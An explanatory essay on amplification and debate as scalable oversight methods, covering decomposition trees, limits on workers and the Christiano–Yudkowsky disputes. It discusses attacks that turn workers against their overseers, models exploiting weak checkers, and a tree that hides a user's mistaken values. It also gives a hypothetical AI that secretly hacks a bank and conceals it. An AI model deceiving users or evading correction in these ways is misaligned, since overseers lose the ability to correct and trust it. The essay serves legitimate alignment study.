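# Amplification and debate: safety from small bounded steps compared with safety from an opposing agent

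## What are amplification and debate, and what problem do they share?

Amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on questions that people can't answer or check unaided. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI model answer those, the person combines the answers, and the model then learns from the result. In debate, two AI agents argue for their answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the agent that wins. Researchers at OpenAI proposed amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) and debate in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Irving, Christiano and Amodei say they found debate while trying to understand amplification better.

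Amplification and debate both belong to a field that most researchers call scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) defines the field's question as whether an overseer with limited abilities can evaluate and steer a more capable system, using far fewer resources. Other papers, including *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), call the field "amplified oversight".

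### Questions whose answers people cannot check

A current AI model is a large mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. A training program sets those numbers by having the model attempt a task repeatedly, scoring each attempt by some measure of success, and adjusting the numbers so that later attempts do better. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), an account for general readers, calls that measure the "training signal" and points out that training needs a source for it.

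In Go, a program can supply the training signal by counting the score. For sorting photographs, people can supply it by labelling a few thousand. Making a simulated robot do a backflip is harder because hardly anyone could control its joints well enough to demonstrate one, but a person can watch an attempt and tell whether it went well. For other tasks, a person can neither demonstrate a good solution nor judge one. OpenAI's examples are designing a city's transit system and securing a large computer network. Christiano and colleagues note that learning from how a transit system turns out would mean waiting about ten years for each piece of feedback.

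The missing training signal is a safety problem as well as a practical one. Developers usually reward something measurable that tends to go along with the real goal, such as how satisfied users say they are. Christiano and colleagues warn that a model that pursues such a proxy hard enough may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They suppose that a function *f* gives the right answer *y* for every situation *x*, and that *f* is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. People then have to train a model to compute *f* and check that the trained model does compute it. They criticize most theoretical work for dealing with the checking and neglecting the training, even though the 2018 papers proposed both amplification and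 debate as ways to train models.

In 2018 the problem lay mostly in the future, but it has since come closer in a somewhat different form. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and the volume could overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand. Yet amplification and debate are still research proposals. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company has used a scalable oversight method in production, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists amplification among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

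### How amplification works

Amplification assumes that a person who cannot do a task can still see what smaller tasks make it up, and can do the smallest of them alone. OpenAI's example is defending a collection of servers and routers. A person can split this into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. Splitting these further eventually leads to questions such as whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

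Suppose a person wants to know which of two transit designs is better. They ask which design would be more useful, which would cost less, and what risks each one carries. A copy of the model answers each subquestion, and the person weighs the answers to decide which design is better. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for this combined system, where H is the human and X is the model. It is slower than X alone but should give better answers. The improvement can be small, because the scheme only needs the subanswers to help somewhat.

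The next step is distillation. The training program collects questions and the combined system's answers to them, and adjusts X until it produces such answers directly, without a person or subquestions. The improved X becomes the person's assistant, and the loop starts again.

At first X answers at random, so the person ignores it and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. With X's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those answers too. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, a beginner's guide with comments by Christiano, explains that if amplification raises the system's ability by *a* and distillation loses *d* of it, each round gains *a* − *d*, so the loop is worth running only while *a* is greater than *d*.

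Human time is scarce, so Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate the person's decisions: which subquestions to ask, and how to combine the answers. That model then stands in for the person in most of the training. Irving and colleagues describe the whole arrangement as three roles:

- The Questioner takes a question and produces subquestions.
- The Answerer takes a question and produces an answer.
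- The Checker takes the question, the subquestions and their answers, and produces the final answer.

The Questioner, the Checker and the Answerer all learn by imitating examples. Christiano and colleagues treat the Questioner and the Checker as one module, since the same person plays both parts. Only the Answerer is used after training.

In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra compares the loop to the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. AlphaGo Zero used a slow search through possible continuations to improve on its network's first guess at a move, then trained the network to predict the search's result. Go has a score, but in amplification nothing outside the loop defines a good answer, so the model has to learn the standard from how the person splits questions and combines the results.

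The subquestions form a tree. A person answers with the help of assistants, each of whom answers as that person would with the help of further assistants, and so on. A worker is the person or model that handles one question in the tree. The ideal version, with perfect imitation and as many copies as needed, is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans consulting HCH". Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, explained on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that HCH is based on one standard for a good answer, which is the answer a person would give after more thought and with more resources. Nobody could run HCH, but amplification is an attempt to train a model that comes close to it.

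Training does not preserve the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect the finished model to reach its answers in its own way, which they consider an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces is often far less efficient than considering it whole.

### How debate works

The basic game in Irving and colleagues has five rules:

1. Both agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
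3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent maximises its chance of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing. The two agents, usually copies of one model, play many debates against each other, and training reinforces whatever led to a win. As in amplification, a model that imitates the human judge can decide most of the games. After training, no debate is needed, because the game can stop after rule 2, with the answer.

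Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, then Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport would not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have changed sides after each statement. The exchange ends when one agent has no reply that it expects would change the judge's mind.

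A debate about whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali leaves out nearly everything one might say about the two places. All the possible points and counterpoints form a huge tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go between two strong players. A novice could not explain why an opening move was good, because the reason lies in all the ways the game might have gone. But the novice can count the score at the end, and the outcome is some evidence about the move. Whether a debate between AI agents gives similar evidence depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

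### Counting the primes up to 1,024

Counting the primes up to 1,024 illustrates both methods. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. OEIS's *Number of primes <= 2^n*, a table in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives 97 up to 512, which leaves 75 in the upper half. Suppose the person in charge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but cannot check a thousand numbers.

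In amplification, the worker at the top splits the range in two and asks how many primes lie between 1 and 512, and how many between 513 and 1,024. The two workers who get these questions split their ranges the same way. After ten halvings, each of the 1,024 workers at the bottom of the tree has one number and reports 1 if it is prime and 0 if it is not. Each worker above the bottom row adds the two numbers it receives and passes the sum up, until the worker at the top adds 97 and 75. Of the tree's 2,047 workers, 1,024 test a number and 1,023 do one addition.

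Training never has to run the whole tree at once. The model first learns to answer for single numbers. The person can then answer for a range of two by asking the model about each number and adding the results, and the model learns those totals too. Each round doubles the range the model can handle, provided that the training questions include small ranges as well as large ones. After ten doublings, the model should give 172 directly. Christiano and colleagues trained a model on a task with the same structure. The question asks for the sum of a function over up to 64 inputs, and each step splits the inputs in half and adds the two results.

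Irving and colleagues themselves use prime counting to illustrate debate, with a range of any size. Alice says there are 172 primes and supports this by giving a count for each half of the range. Bob, who wins only if he can show that her total is wrong, names the half he disputes. Alice then splits that half, and Bob chooses again. In the debate shown in the table, Alice is right throughout and Bob disputes the lower half in each of the first nine rounds.

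| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count, lower half | Alice's count, upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 97 | 75 |
| 2 | 1–512 | 54 | 43 |
| 3 | 1–256 | 31 | 23 |
| 4 | 1–128 | 18 | 13 |
| 5 | 1–64 | 11 | 7 |
| 6 | 1–32 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 1–16 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1–4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1–2 | 0 | 1 |

In round 10, each half is a single number. Alice has said that 1 is not prime and that 2 is. Bob disputes the claim about 2, the judge tests it, and Alice wins. Bob cannot win by any path if Alice's total is true and she counts honestly. For example, if he had disputed the upper half every time, the last number would have been 1,024. Alice would have said that it is not prime, and the judge could have confirmed this because it is even.

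The judge has checked ten sums and tested one number, but has no direct evidence about the other 1,023. The debate supports the total of 172 only because Bob chose the path and would have gained by steering it toward a false count if Alice had given one. For a range of about a million, the debate would take twenty rounds, while the amplification tree would have about a million workers in its bottom row. Barnes drew the same comparison for Filan, saying that amplification trains a model to imitate all the parts of the tree, while debate takes one path down it.

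### Bounded workers and unrestricted agents

In theory, the two methods can handle equally hard questions. Irving and colleagues show this using PSPACE, a standard class containing every problem a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists can define this class through games between two players, which matches debate, or through procedures that call themselves on smaller problems, which matches amplification. The result assumes ideal players and workers, so it leaves open how either method would fare with real models and people.

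The methods differ in what is supposed to keep the system safe. Amplification limits how much each worker thinks. A worker gets one question, asks a fixed number of subquestions, and gives an answer. If the question concerns a hundred-page document, the worker is allowed to read only small parts of it. In the prime count, each worker either splits a range and adds two numbers or tests a single number. This property is called locality, and the hope is that such small steps make it hard for harmful plans to form.

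Debate has no such limit. Irving and colleagues stress that it "does not restrict the structure of the agents", and they want this freedom because a safe method that made AI systems weaker would lose out to unsafe ones. Alice may find her 172 by any means, and may search as widely as her computing power allows for the statement most likely to win. Debate relies instead on adversarial checking by Bob, an equally strong agent that wins by exposing a false count.

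## Why would short, bounded steps make amplification safe?

People often argue that amplification is safe because no worker thinks long enough to be dangerous. To deceive the people in charge, a worker would need time and some view of the whole situation, and it has neither. In the prime count, the worker at the top of the tree has no chance to work out who wants the total or what it could gain by reporting a different one.

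This is true of each worker, but a tree of 2,047 workers does far more thinking than any one of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that a system of well-behaved parts can still behave badly. The case for amplification therefore needs a further assumption, and he did not know which one Christiano wanted to use. Christiano answered the critique point by point.

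### Christiano's version of the argument

Christiano replied that he was not inferring the goodness of the whole from the goodness of the parts. In his view, a system goes wrong because of specific pressures inside it, which he calls problematic optimization. This is a search for outcomes that the people in charge do not want. A program that tries out thousands of messages until it finds one that fools a reviewer is an example. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimization, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding any, and repeat. Four premises have to hold for the plan to work:

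1. A single worker, within its limits, does no problematic optimization.
2. Combining workers into a tree adds none.
3. Distillation adds none either, so the model that learns the tree's answers is as harmless as the workers and the tree were.
4. Nothing that a worker reads, whether it comes from outside or from another worker, can turn it against the people in charge.

The reasoning then resembles a proof by induction. The first workers are harmless, so the first tree is harmless, and so is the model that learns from it. That model supplies the workers for the next tree, and the same reasoning applies. After many rounds the model may be far more capable than the person who started the loop, but no round introduced problematic optimization.

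Cotra lists similar conditions in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Amplification and distillation must each preserve alignment, which means roughly that the AI keeps trying to do what people want. She considers these conditions necessary but probably not sufficient. At least some people must also be able to keep improving by delegating, until they can solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. Otherwise, amplification might be safe but stop getting better.

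"Safe" has a limited meaning here. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), notes that Christiano does not promise an agent that never misunderstands a command or never does anything catastrophic. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he expects the trained workers to make mistakes "all over the place". He wants workers to stay harmless even when they are much less competent than the people they imitate.

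Short steps play a smaller part in this argument than in the popular one. In the first round, a worker does little because it isn't capable of more. By the last round of the prime count, a worker given the range 1–512 answers 97 in a single step, replacing the work of 1,023 earlier workers. That step is still short, but the worker may do a lot in it. From the second round on, a worker is harmless only if distillation kept it harmless.

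Christiano concedes that harmless agents can together carry out harmful optimization, so the premise about combination needs a separate argument. The limits on workers mostly support the premises about the single worker and its inputs.

### Limits on time

Developers can limit how long a worker thinks, what it reads, and what training rewards it for. These limits guard against different harms, and a worker can be under one without the others, though people often conflate them. For example, a program may be limited to one second per move in a long game but receive its reward when the game ends. It still learns to plan hundreds of moves ahead.

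The time limit should stop a worker from developing a project of its own. Christiano described to Yudkowsky a tree of people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, and none of them sees the whole picture. Saunders puts the limit at between fifteen minutes and a day.

The one-day limit also has a practical reason. Training by imitation needs many examples of a worker dealing with a question from start to finish, and according to Yudkowsky, Christiano could not get enough of them if each person worked for a month. One person can produce about 250 one-day examples in a working year but only twelve one-month examples. Neither man suggested that people become dangerous if they work for more than a day.

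A trained worker also may not share a person's limits. Cotra points out that a model can run much faster than the person it imitates. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, put one model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, meaning that it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. A limit of one day, or even one hour, of clock time would therefore restrict a model much less than a person. Developers would have to limit computation instead.

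### Limits on input

Limiting a worker's input protects it from attacks. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. If a worker goes wrong at random on one day in a million, ten copies will almost never go wrong together, so the others can overrule the bad one. But an argument that persuades one copy will persuade all ten, so the copies can't correct one another.

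Saunders distinguishes two kinds of worker, which he calls overseers. A high-bandwidth overseer may read as much as it can in its allotted time. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this limit covers both the original question and the answers it gets back. It can pass anything else to other workers without reading it.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10<sup>8</sup> inputs would contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming this of one of around 10<sup>30</sup>. He wasn't sure where between those sizes attacks would start to appear. Saunders calculated that with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10<sup>8</sup> inputs are only enough for every two-word phrase, and 10<sup>30</sup> are enough for phrases of about seven words.

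People could test Christiano's lower number. Someone who makes up a question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, so ten people would produce two million. He suspects that even a slightly selective search would find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as often as random questions would. If so, a small team could check the equivalent of a hundred million random questions. Christiano had not run this search, but he wrote that he would be surprised if it found an attack on a careful person.

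The tree as a whole still has to deal with long and possibly malicious material. Christiano hopes that splitting a question makes it simpler, and that simple enough questions contain no attacks. Let *k*<sub>0</sub> be the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split further, and *k*<sub>A</sub> the complexity of the simplest attack on one worker. If *k*<sub>0</sub> is smaller than *k*<sub>A</sub> and every split produces simpler parts, the tree can break any question into parts that all fall below *k*<sub>A</sub>, so an attack on the tree has to be more complex than an attack on one worker. Building trees out of trees should increase the complexity an attack needs each time, until nobody could construct one.

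To make this precise, Christiano imagines a well-meaning person who picks questions at random, and writes µ(Q) for the probability that this person picks question Q. The complexity of Q is *k*(Q) = −log µ(Q), so unlikely questions count as complex. Half of the time, the person first picks some other question and then takes one of its subquestions. If every question has N subquestions, the probability of a subquestion Q′ is at least

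µ(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) Σ µ(Q<sub>i</sub>),

where the sum runs over all the questions Q<sub>i</sub> that could lead to Q′. It follows that Q′ is simpler than Q if Q makes up less than 1/(2N) of this sum. Suppose a worker asks when a certain event happened. The original question might have been whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu, or any of a great many others. Because so many questions lead to it, the subquestion is simpler than each of them. With sixteen subquestions, each has to leave out about five bits of information about the original question, since 2 × 16 = 2<sup>5</sup>. Christiano is certain that this is not the right definition of complexity and expects that researchers can find a better one.

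### Limits on reward

A worker with little time and little to read can still learn bad habits from its training. If the reward depends on distant results, training reinforces whatever steps produce them, including ones no person would approve of. The alternative is to judge each step separately.

*MONA*, a description of one such training method, gives several reasons for doing this. An agent that takes a single action has fewer ways to tamper with the sensors or evaluations behind its score. An agent with a longer plan can use its early steps to create situations unlike any people have experienced, where they will find it harder to foresee the effects of its later actions. Developers can also make the steps small enough that one bad step does limited damage. Finally, rewarding an agent for distant results gives it more reason to pursue subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring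 resources.

David Lindner, who worked on MONA, told Filan on AXRP (2025) that an agent trained this way can still contribute to long-term plans, because the person giving feedback looks ahead and approves steps that belong to a good plan. The person does not approve plans they cannot understand, even though some might have worked. The agent therefore has no incentive to choose a step for a hidden benefit later.

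Cotra describes a similar approach as narrow reinforcement learning, in which people reward an agent's choices for being reasonable. Broad reinforcement learning instead rewards the eventual consequences. The two are easy to confuse, as they were in the comments below *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. One reader worried that an agent might create situations in which its choices look especially good, like a villain who stages a public threat to be seen defeating it. Another suggested rewarding each step with V(s<sub>1</sub>) − V(s<sub>0</sub>), the change in how good the situation seems to a person. The negative reward for staging the threat would then cancel the reward for defeating it.

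Over two steps, however, this reward adds up to

[V(s<sub>1</sub>) − V(s<sub>0</sub>)] + [V(s<sub>2</sub>) − V(s<sub>1</sub>)] = V(s<sub>2</sub>) − V(s<sub>0</sub>).

The middle rating cancels when the rewards are added, and the same happens over a thousand steps. An agent that maximises the total is therefore maximising the final rating, which narrow reinforcement learning was supposed to avoid. The answer in the discussion was that this is acceptable over short time horizons. So the agent must be rewarded at every step, and it must also count only the rewards from the current step and those soon after it.

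### What the limits cost

Tight limits may leave the workers too weak to be useful. Yudkowsky doubted that people of below-average intelligence who each live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel, however many of them there were. Christiano thought that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers. He proposed that the two of them run an experiment on simple tasks where their expectations differed.

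The limit on input more clearly reduces what the model can do. A person who speaks French and English can translate a sentence without knowing how they do it, so they cannot split the job into parts. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposes splitting it anyway, so that no worker sees the whole sentence, which makes the translation worse. After enough rounds, the model may know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", a worker who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He leaves open whether enough copies of this worker could still become arbitrarily smart. He suggests that the model could learn to use outside sources, including human experts, but deciding when to trust them brings back some of the risk.

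Christiano is more optimistic about recognising images. Saunders quotes his account of a game where two debaters disagree about a picture. One claims that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines at the edge of the left ear meet at an angle of 60 degrees. The claims get smaller until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily and that an amplification tree could follow the same steps in reverse. A commenter replied that this works only if people can put the difference into words. People can tell two similar faces apart without being able to explain how.

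Limiting a worker's input has a downside for safety as well as ability. One reason to trust a worker is that it thinks like a person and has common sense about what people want, which Saunders counts in favour of high-bandwidth oversight. With low-bandwidth oversight, he says, people have to work out explicit reasoning procedures for the AI to learn. The input limit therefore protects workers against attacks but removes part of the evidence that they were harmless to begin with.

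Low-bandwidth oversight might also be unable to compete with less careful methods. Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would make his approach "almost totally doomed", because other developers would get ahead. Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he understood that it relied on low-bandwidth workers. One commenter on his article saw a possible "giant hole" in the feasibility of HCH, because knowledge that people cannot put into words might give better results and adding more workers might not make up the difference.

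High-bandwidth oversight avoids much of this drawback, and Saunders thought that developers could already try some version of it. But a larger tree is more likely to contain a corrupted worker, who can then pass the attack on to others. The comments on his article include the compromise of having a high-bandwidth tree design the low-bandwidth worker. A tree of 10<sup>20</sup> workers might be almost certain to fail, while one of 10<sup>15</sup> might be safe and still large enough to design the worker. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody in the discussion had a way to estimate the real ones.

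### Why imitation matters

The limits restrict what a worker can do, and imitation is supposed to control its intentions. A model that copies a person exactly has that person's intentions as well as their abilities, and training has added nothing else. Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in Christiano's proposal.

He explained its appeal with what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily reward success by running a candidate program and counting its moves. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. It would still get the full reward, because checking that a program solves the cube is much easier than checking that it does nothing else. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would not write a program with this hidden behavior.

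*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR AI, compares training methods in a similar way. Many methods use helper models to score or check the main model, and the main model may learn to exploit the helpers' weaknesses. The article rates the incentive to do this as low for imitation learning and high for debate. For amplification by imitation, it rates the main model's ability to exploit its helpers as high, so the protection comes from the low incentive.

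Exact imitation may be out of reach. Yudkowsky argued that it is generally harder than doing the task well. For example, it would be easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a famous historical Go player, than one whose play a scholar could not distinguish from Shusaku's. An AI that could imitate a person perfectly might have to be smarter than the person, and developers would need to trust that AI before they had a safe way to train it.

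Whether inexact imitation is safe depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky would accept a model that behaved exactly like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent. He would not accept one that only seemed human to human judges, since it could have any harmful property the judges failed to notice. Christiano gave a simpler example in an online discussion with Irving. A robot that approximately copies the movements of someone picking up a glass may not pick up the glass.

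Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He hoped that a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's thinking could recognise when an action served a hidden purpose. He also wanted ways to find situations where a model was likely to behave badly, or to prove that it would not. He considered both problems hard, and said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either turned out to be impossible.

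Amplification seemed less adversarial to Irving than debate because it uses pure supervised learning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. But he wrote that neither he nor Christiano was happy "to lean very hard on that feature". Ideally, one could say that any model with a perfect score on amplification's training objective is safe. An argument that depends on supervised learning can't support that claim, because a model that reached the same score in another way might be dangerous. Christiano also expected to combine imitation with reinforcement learning in the long run.

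Supervised learning does not prevent dangerous searches in the tree either. In the discussion with Irving, Christiano described a worker that gives its task to two copies of itself, makes up a third answer at random, and keeps the best of the three. The copies do the same, so the tree tries a huge number of answers and returns the one the workers rate highest. Christiano considered this as dangerous as reinforcement learning, even though the model that learns from the tree only imitates it.

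## Can harmless steps combine into something harmful?

Christiano's induction works only if a tree of harmless workers is itself harmless. Neither he nor his critics think this follows automatically. In a discussion with Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on his proposals, Christiano wrote that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned, and so can a long computation that an aligned person carries out step by step. He hopes to find ways of combining workers that make the tree more capable while keeping it harmless, but Yudkowsky could not see how that would work.

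### Good people running a machine they do not understand

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. Someone who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling pieces of paper. The rules are so good that the room as a whole can hold a conversation in Chinese. Searle argued that the room can't understand Chinese, because the person inside doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks it can. He argues that if the room orders a meal in Chinese, the person's taste in food has no effect on the order. By the same reasoning, a kind person in the room can't make the room's plans kind.

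He then replaces the room with a Turing machine, a very simple computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Good people carry out its steps by hand without knowing what program it is running, and the program could be harmful. It wouldn't help to let them write a different symbol whenever they had moral objections, because they can't tell from a single symbol what the program is for. Yudkowsky called Christiano's tree of one-day workers a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps fair.

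Both examples illustrate that people's good intentions apply only to what they understand. In the prime count, the worker who adds 97 and 75 may not know why anyone wants the total. This does no harm, because the procedure's designer understands all of it. Yudkowsky worries about trees that nobody understands as a whole.

Yudkowsky tested the idea by asking how a tree of workers would invent Hessian-free optimization if each worker started the day knowing only arithmetic, was bright enough to learn algebra by evening, and then stopped for good. Hessian-free optimization trains neural networks using second derivatives, which measure how quickly a slope is changing, without writing out the full table of them. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have a trillion entries. Yudkowsky admitted that the method was already out of date, but he chose it because he knew of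 no everyday comparison that explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but someone without calculus would be very unlikely to invent a similar comparison for the whole method.

Workers could leave notes, but each new worker would have only a day to learn what the notes meant. Yudkowsky concluded that the tree might succeed only if its workers ran a program that did the understanding for them. They would then be like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. They could not tell whether the tree was using Hessian-free optimization for good or evil, so their own goodness would not be evidence that the result was good.

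One reader of a later debate took Yudkowsky to believe that a plan can succeed in causing particular effects far in the future only if something reasoned about that future. On this view, if a tree of workers who each consider only the next step produces such a plan, either the workers were looking further ahead than people thought, or the tree was doing so and the workers were its hardware. Evan Hubinger, defending a related approach in that debate, replied that he did not consider HCH dangerous but that it was probably not capable enough.

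### Where the danger comes from

Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures and "isn't a thing that magically happens". The Turing machine example shows that good parts don't guarantee a good system, but it doesn't show that a system becomes harmful merely by having many parts. The operators do harm only if their program searches for harmful outcomes, and something must have caused it to do so. On this view, people should ask whether a tree contains a process that selects answers for the wrong reasons. If it doesn't, the workers can safely be ignorant of the whole.

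This reply deals with harmful searches, but a tree might also drift away from good answers without searching for anything. Yudkowsky's example is a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to predict the state that the first would reach after 100 steps, starts the first network from that state, and then repeats this with 200 steps. If the original network cannot improve indefinitely, the later rounds only bring it to whatever state it eventually settles into. The result may then stop playing to win, because nothing in the process checks its moves against the score of a game.

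Amplification has no outside score either, so it depends on where the workers' own thinking would lead. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked. He didn't see this as a strong objection because he believed people's answers would eventually become good enough.

Christiano conceded that aligned workers can carry out unaligned optimization, in which case "we're back to square one". Amplification works only if people can make the tree more capable without introducing such optimization. Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about whether cognitive work can be split up in a way that allows this. The question is easier to discuss with particular decompositions, and Christiano and Saunders have each described one that goes wrong.

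### A search made of short steps

Christiano's example came up in the discussion with Irving, after Wei Dai asked how amplification would help to design a strong cipher. One subtask is to try to break a proposed cipher, and Dai thought the person in charge would have to be an expert codebreaker to split up that task. In debate, or in amplification with reinforcement learning, the person would only have to recognise a successful attack. Christiano answered that a tree trained purely by imitation could get the same effect. He gave the example of the best-of-three scheme, in which each worker compares two copies' answers with a random guess of its own.

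The workers at the bottom have nobody to delegate to, so they guess. Every worker contributes one random candidate, so the workers in a tree with *n* layers of delegation below the top worker try 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> − 1 candidates. With ten layers, as in the prime count, they try 2,047.

The tree returns the candidate the workers rate highest, which may not be the best one for the people in charge. Suppose one random candidate in a thousand is misleading, meaning that workers prefer it to any honest answer. If a misleading candidate appears anywhere in the tree, it wins every comparison with an honest one on the way to the top.

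| Layers of delegation | Random candidates | Chance that the tree returns a misleading answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 63 | 6% |
| 10 | 2,047 | 87% |
| 12 | 8,191 | over 99.9% |

The figure of one in a thousand is made up, but the pattern does not depend on it. Even if only one candidate in a million were misleading, a tree with twenty layers would return a misleading answer about 88% of the time. No worker in these trees wants to mislead anyone, and each one only makes a guess and compares three proposals.

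In reinforcement learning, a program tries many answers and adjusts the model to favour those with high scores. A model that learns from this tree also comes to favour answers with high ratings. Distillation reduces the computation needed for the search because the improved model can replace a whole subtree in the next round. Christiano estimates that the process takes about as much total computation as reinforcement learning and is about as dangerous.

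He wanted a different decomposition, and saw no reason why finding one should require an expert codebreaker. But he agreed that some problems can only be solved by trying things and seeing what happens. People would then have to "sanitize" the candidates by changing how workers generate them, how workers evaluate them, or both. He pointed out that reinforcement learning would need the same precautions. So on such problems, splitting the work into short steps provides no protection by itself.

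The precautions matter more when a candidate can easily fool its raters. A worker can test an attack on a cipher by using it to read a secret message. Workers have no such test for a transit plan that will take ten years to build, so a bad but persuasive plan is much more likely to fool them. This problem doesn't arise in the prime count, because its workers add up numbers and never choose between answers.

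### Optimizing for a guess about the user

A tree can also go wrong without any random guessing. Saunders considers a worker who splits the question "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to those values?" Christiano had used much the same example in *Universality and security amplification*.

Both questions look harmless, and both workers may answer honestly. But the first worker can only describe the user's values approximately, and the second then looks for the action that scores highest by that description. If the description is wrong, the user would want to correct it. A correction would lead to actions that score worse by the mistaken description, so the highest-scoring action may be one that keeps the user from finding the mistake. No worker in the tree decided to deceive the user, since the first only described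 the values and the second had no reason to doubt the description.

Saunders describes this decomposition as not "corrigible". Roughly, a corrigible AI tries to be helpful and keeps the user in control, which includes letting the user correct it. Dai tested this idea with a hypothetical AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks a bank, not knowing that this is against the user's morals. Christiano considered this a failure of competence, but thought it would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI kept the hack secret *because* it knew the user would object. He thought people could more plausibly rule out failures of corrigibility, since they require the AI to actively work against correction.

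Christiano doubted that asking for the best action according to some set of values could ever be made reliably corrigible, even with a very good description of the values and only mild optimization. He would have the worker treat a description V as only its best guess at what the user values, and ask what to do given that guess. The worker then has a reason to check with the user before doing anything drastic, which it would lack if it took V as settled.

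The same applies to much smaller tasks. Christiano's example is a worker who asks for the fastest way to make the user toast. It would be safer to ask for the method's pros and cons at the same time, so that whoever devises the method also has to consider what is wrong with it. If a worker planning backwards from a goal arrives at a step that stops a "meddlesome human" from interfering, it should recognise that the step is bad.

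Dai had misread Christiano's original example, and he thought Saunders had too. Dai had assumed that a description of someone's values would include how uncertain the description was. Christiano admitted that he did not know exactly what a worker should do to remain corrigible. People would be training workers to follow a distinction that some careful readers of the proposal had missed.

### What a worker cannot see in a fragment

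Dai also argued that small pieces of a question may not contain enough for a worker to behave corrigibly. He extended Christiano's example of a translator who can translate a sentence but can't explain how, so the translation gets worse when the sentence is divided up and nobody sees all of it. A person's sense of how to be helpful may be stored in the brain in the same way. If so, people can use it only on the kind of input they learned it from, which is a whole request from someone whose situation they know something about.

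He said that when he tries to be corrigible himself, he forms a picture of the user from what he has been told and what he knows about people in general, and uses it to work out what the request means. Then he looks for an action that balances the literal request, the user's morals and values and, above all, the user's control over the outcome. He could not spell out most of this as explicit rules. A worker who can respond only to short, common questions would therefore take requests too literally. Natural language is full of ambiguities that someone with a shallow grasp of it often fails to notice.

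For translation, Christiano proposed letting the tree learn from outside sources, such as human experts. Dai saw two problems with doing the same for corrigibility. First, if the small workers contribute only literal-minded steps, it is unclear why developers should use them instead of training a model directly on the outside sources. Second, developers would again have to choose between large and small pieces, because showing the experts large pieces risks exposing them to an attack, while small pieces don't draw out what they know. Dai saw no clear way for a model to learn corrigibility safely.

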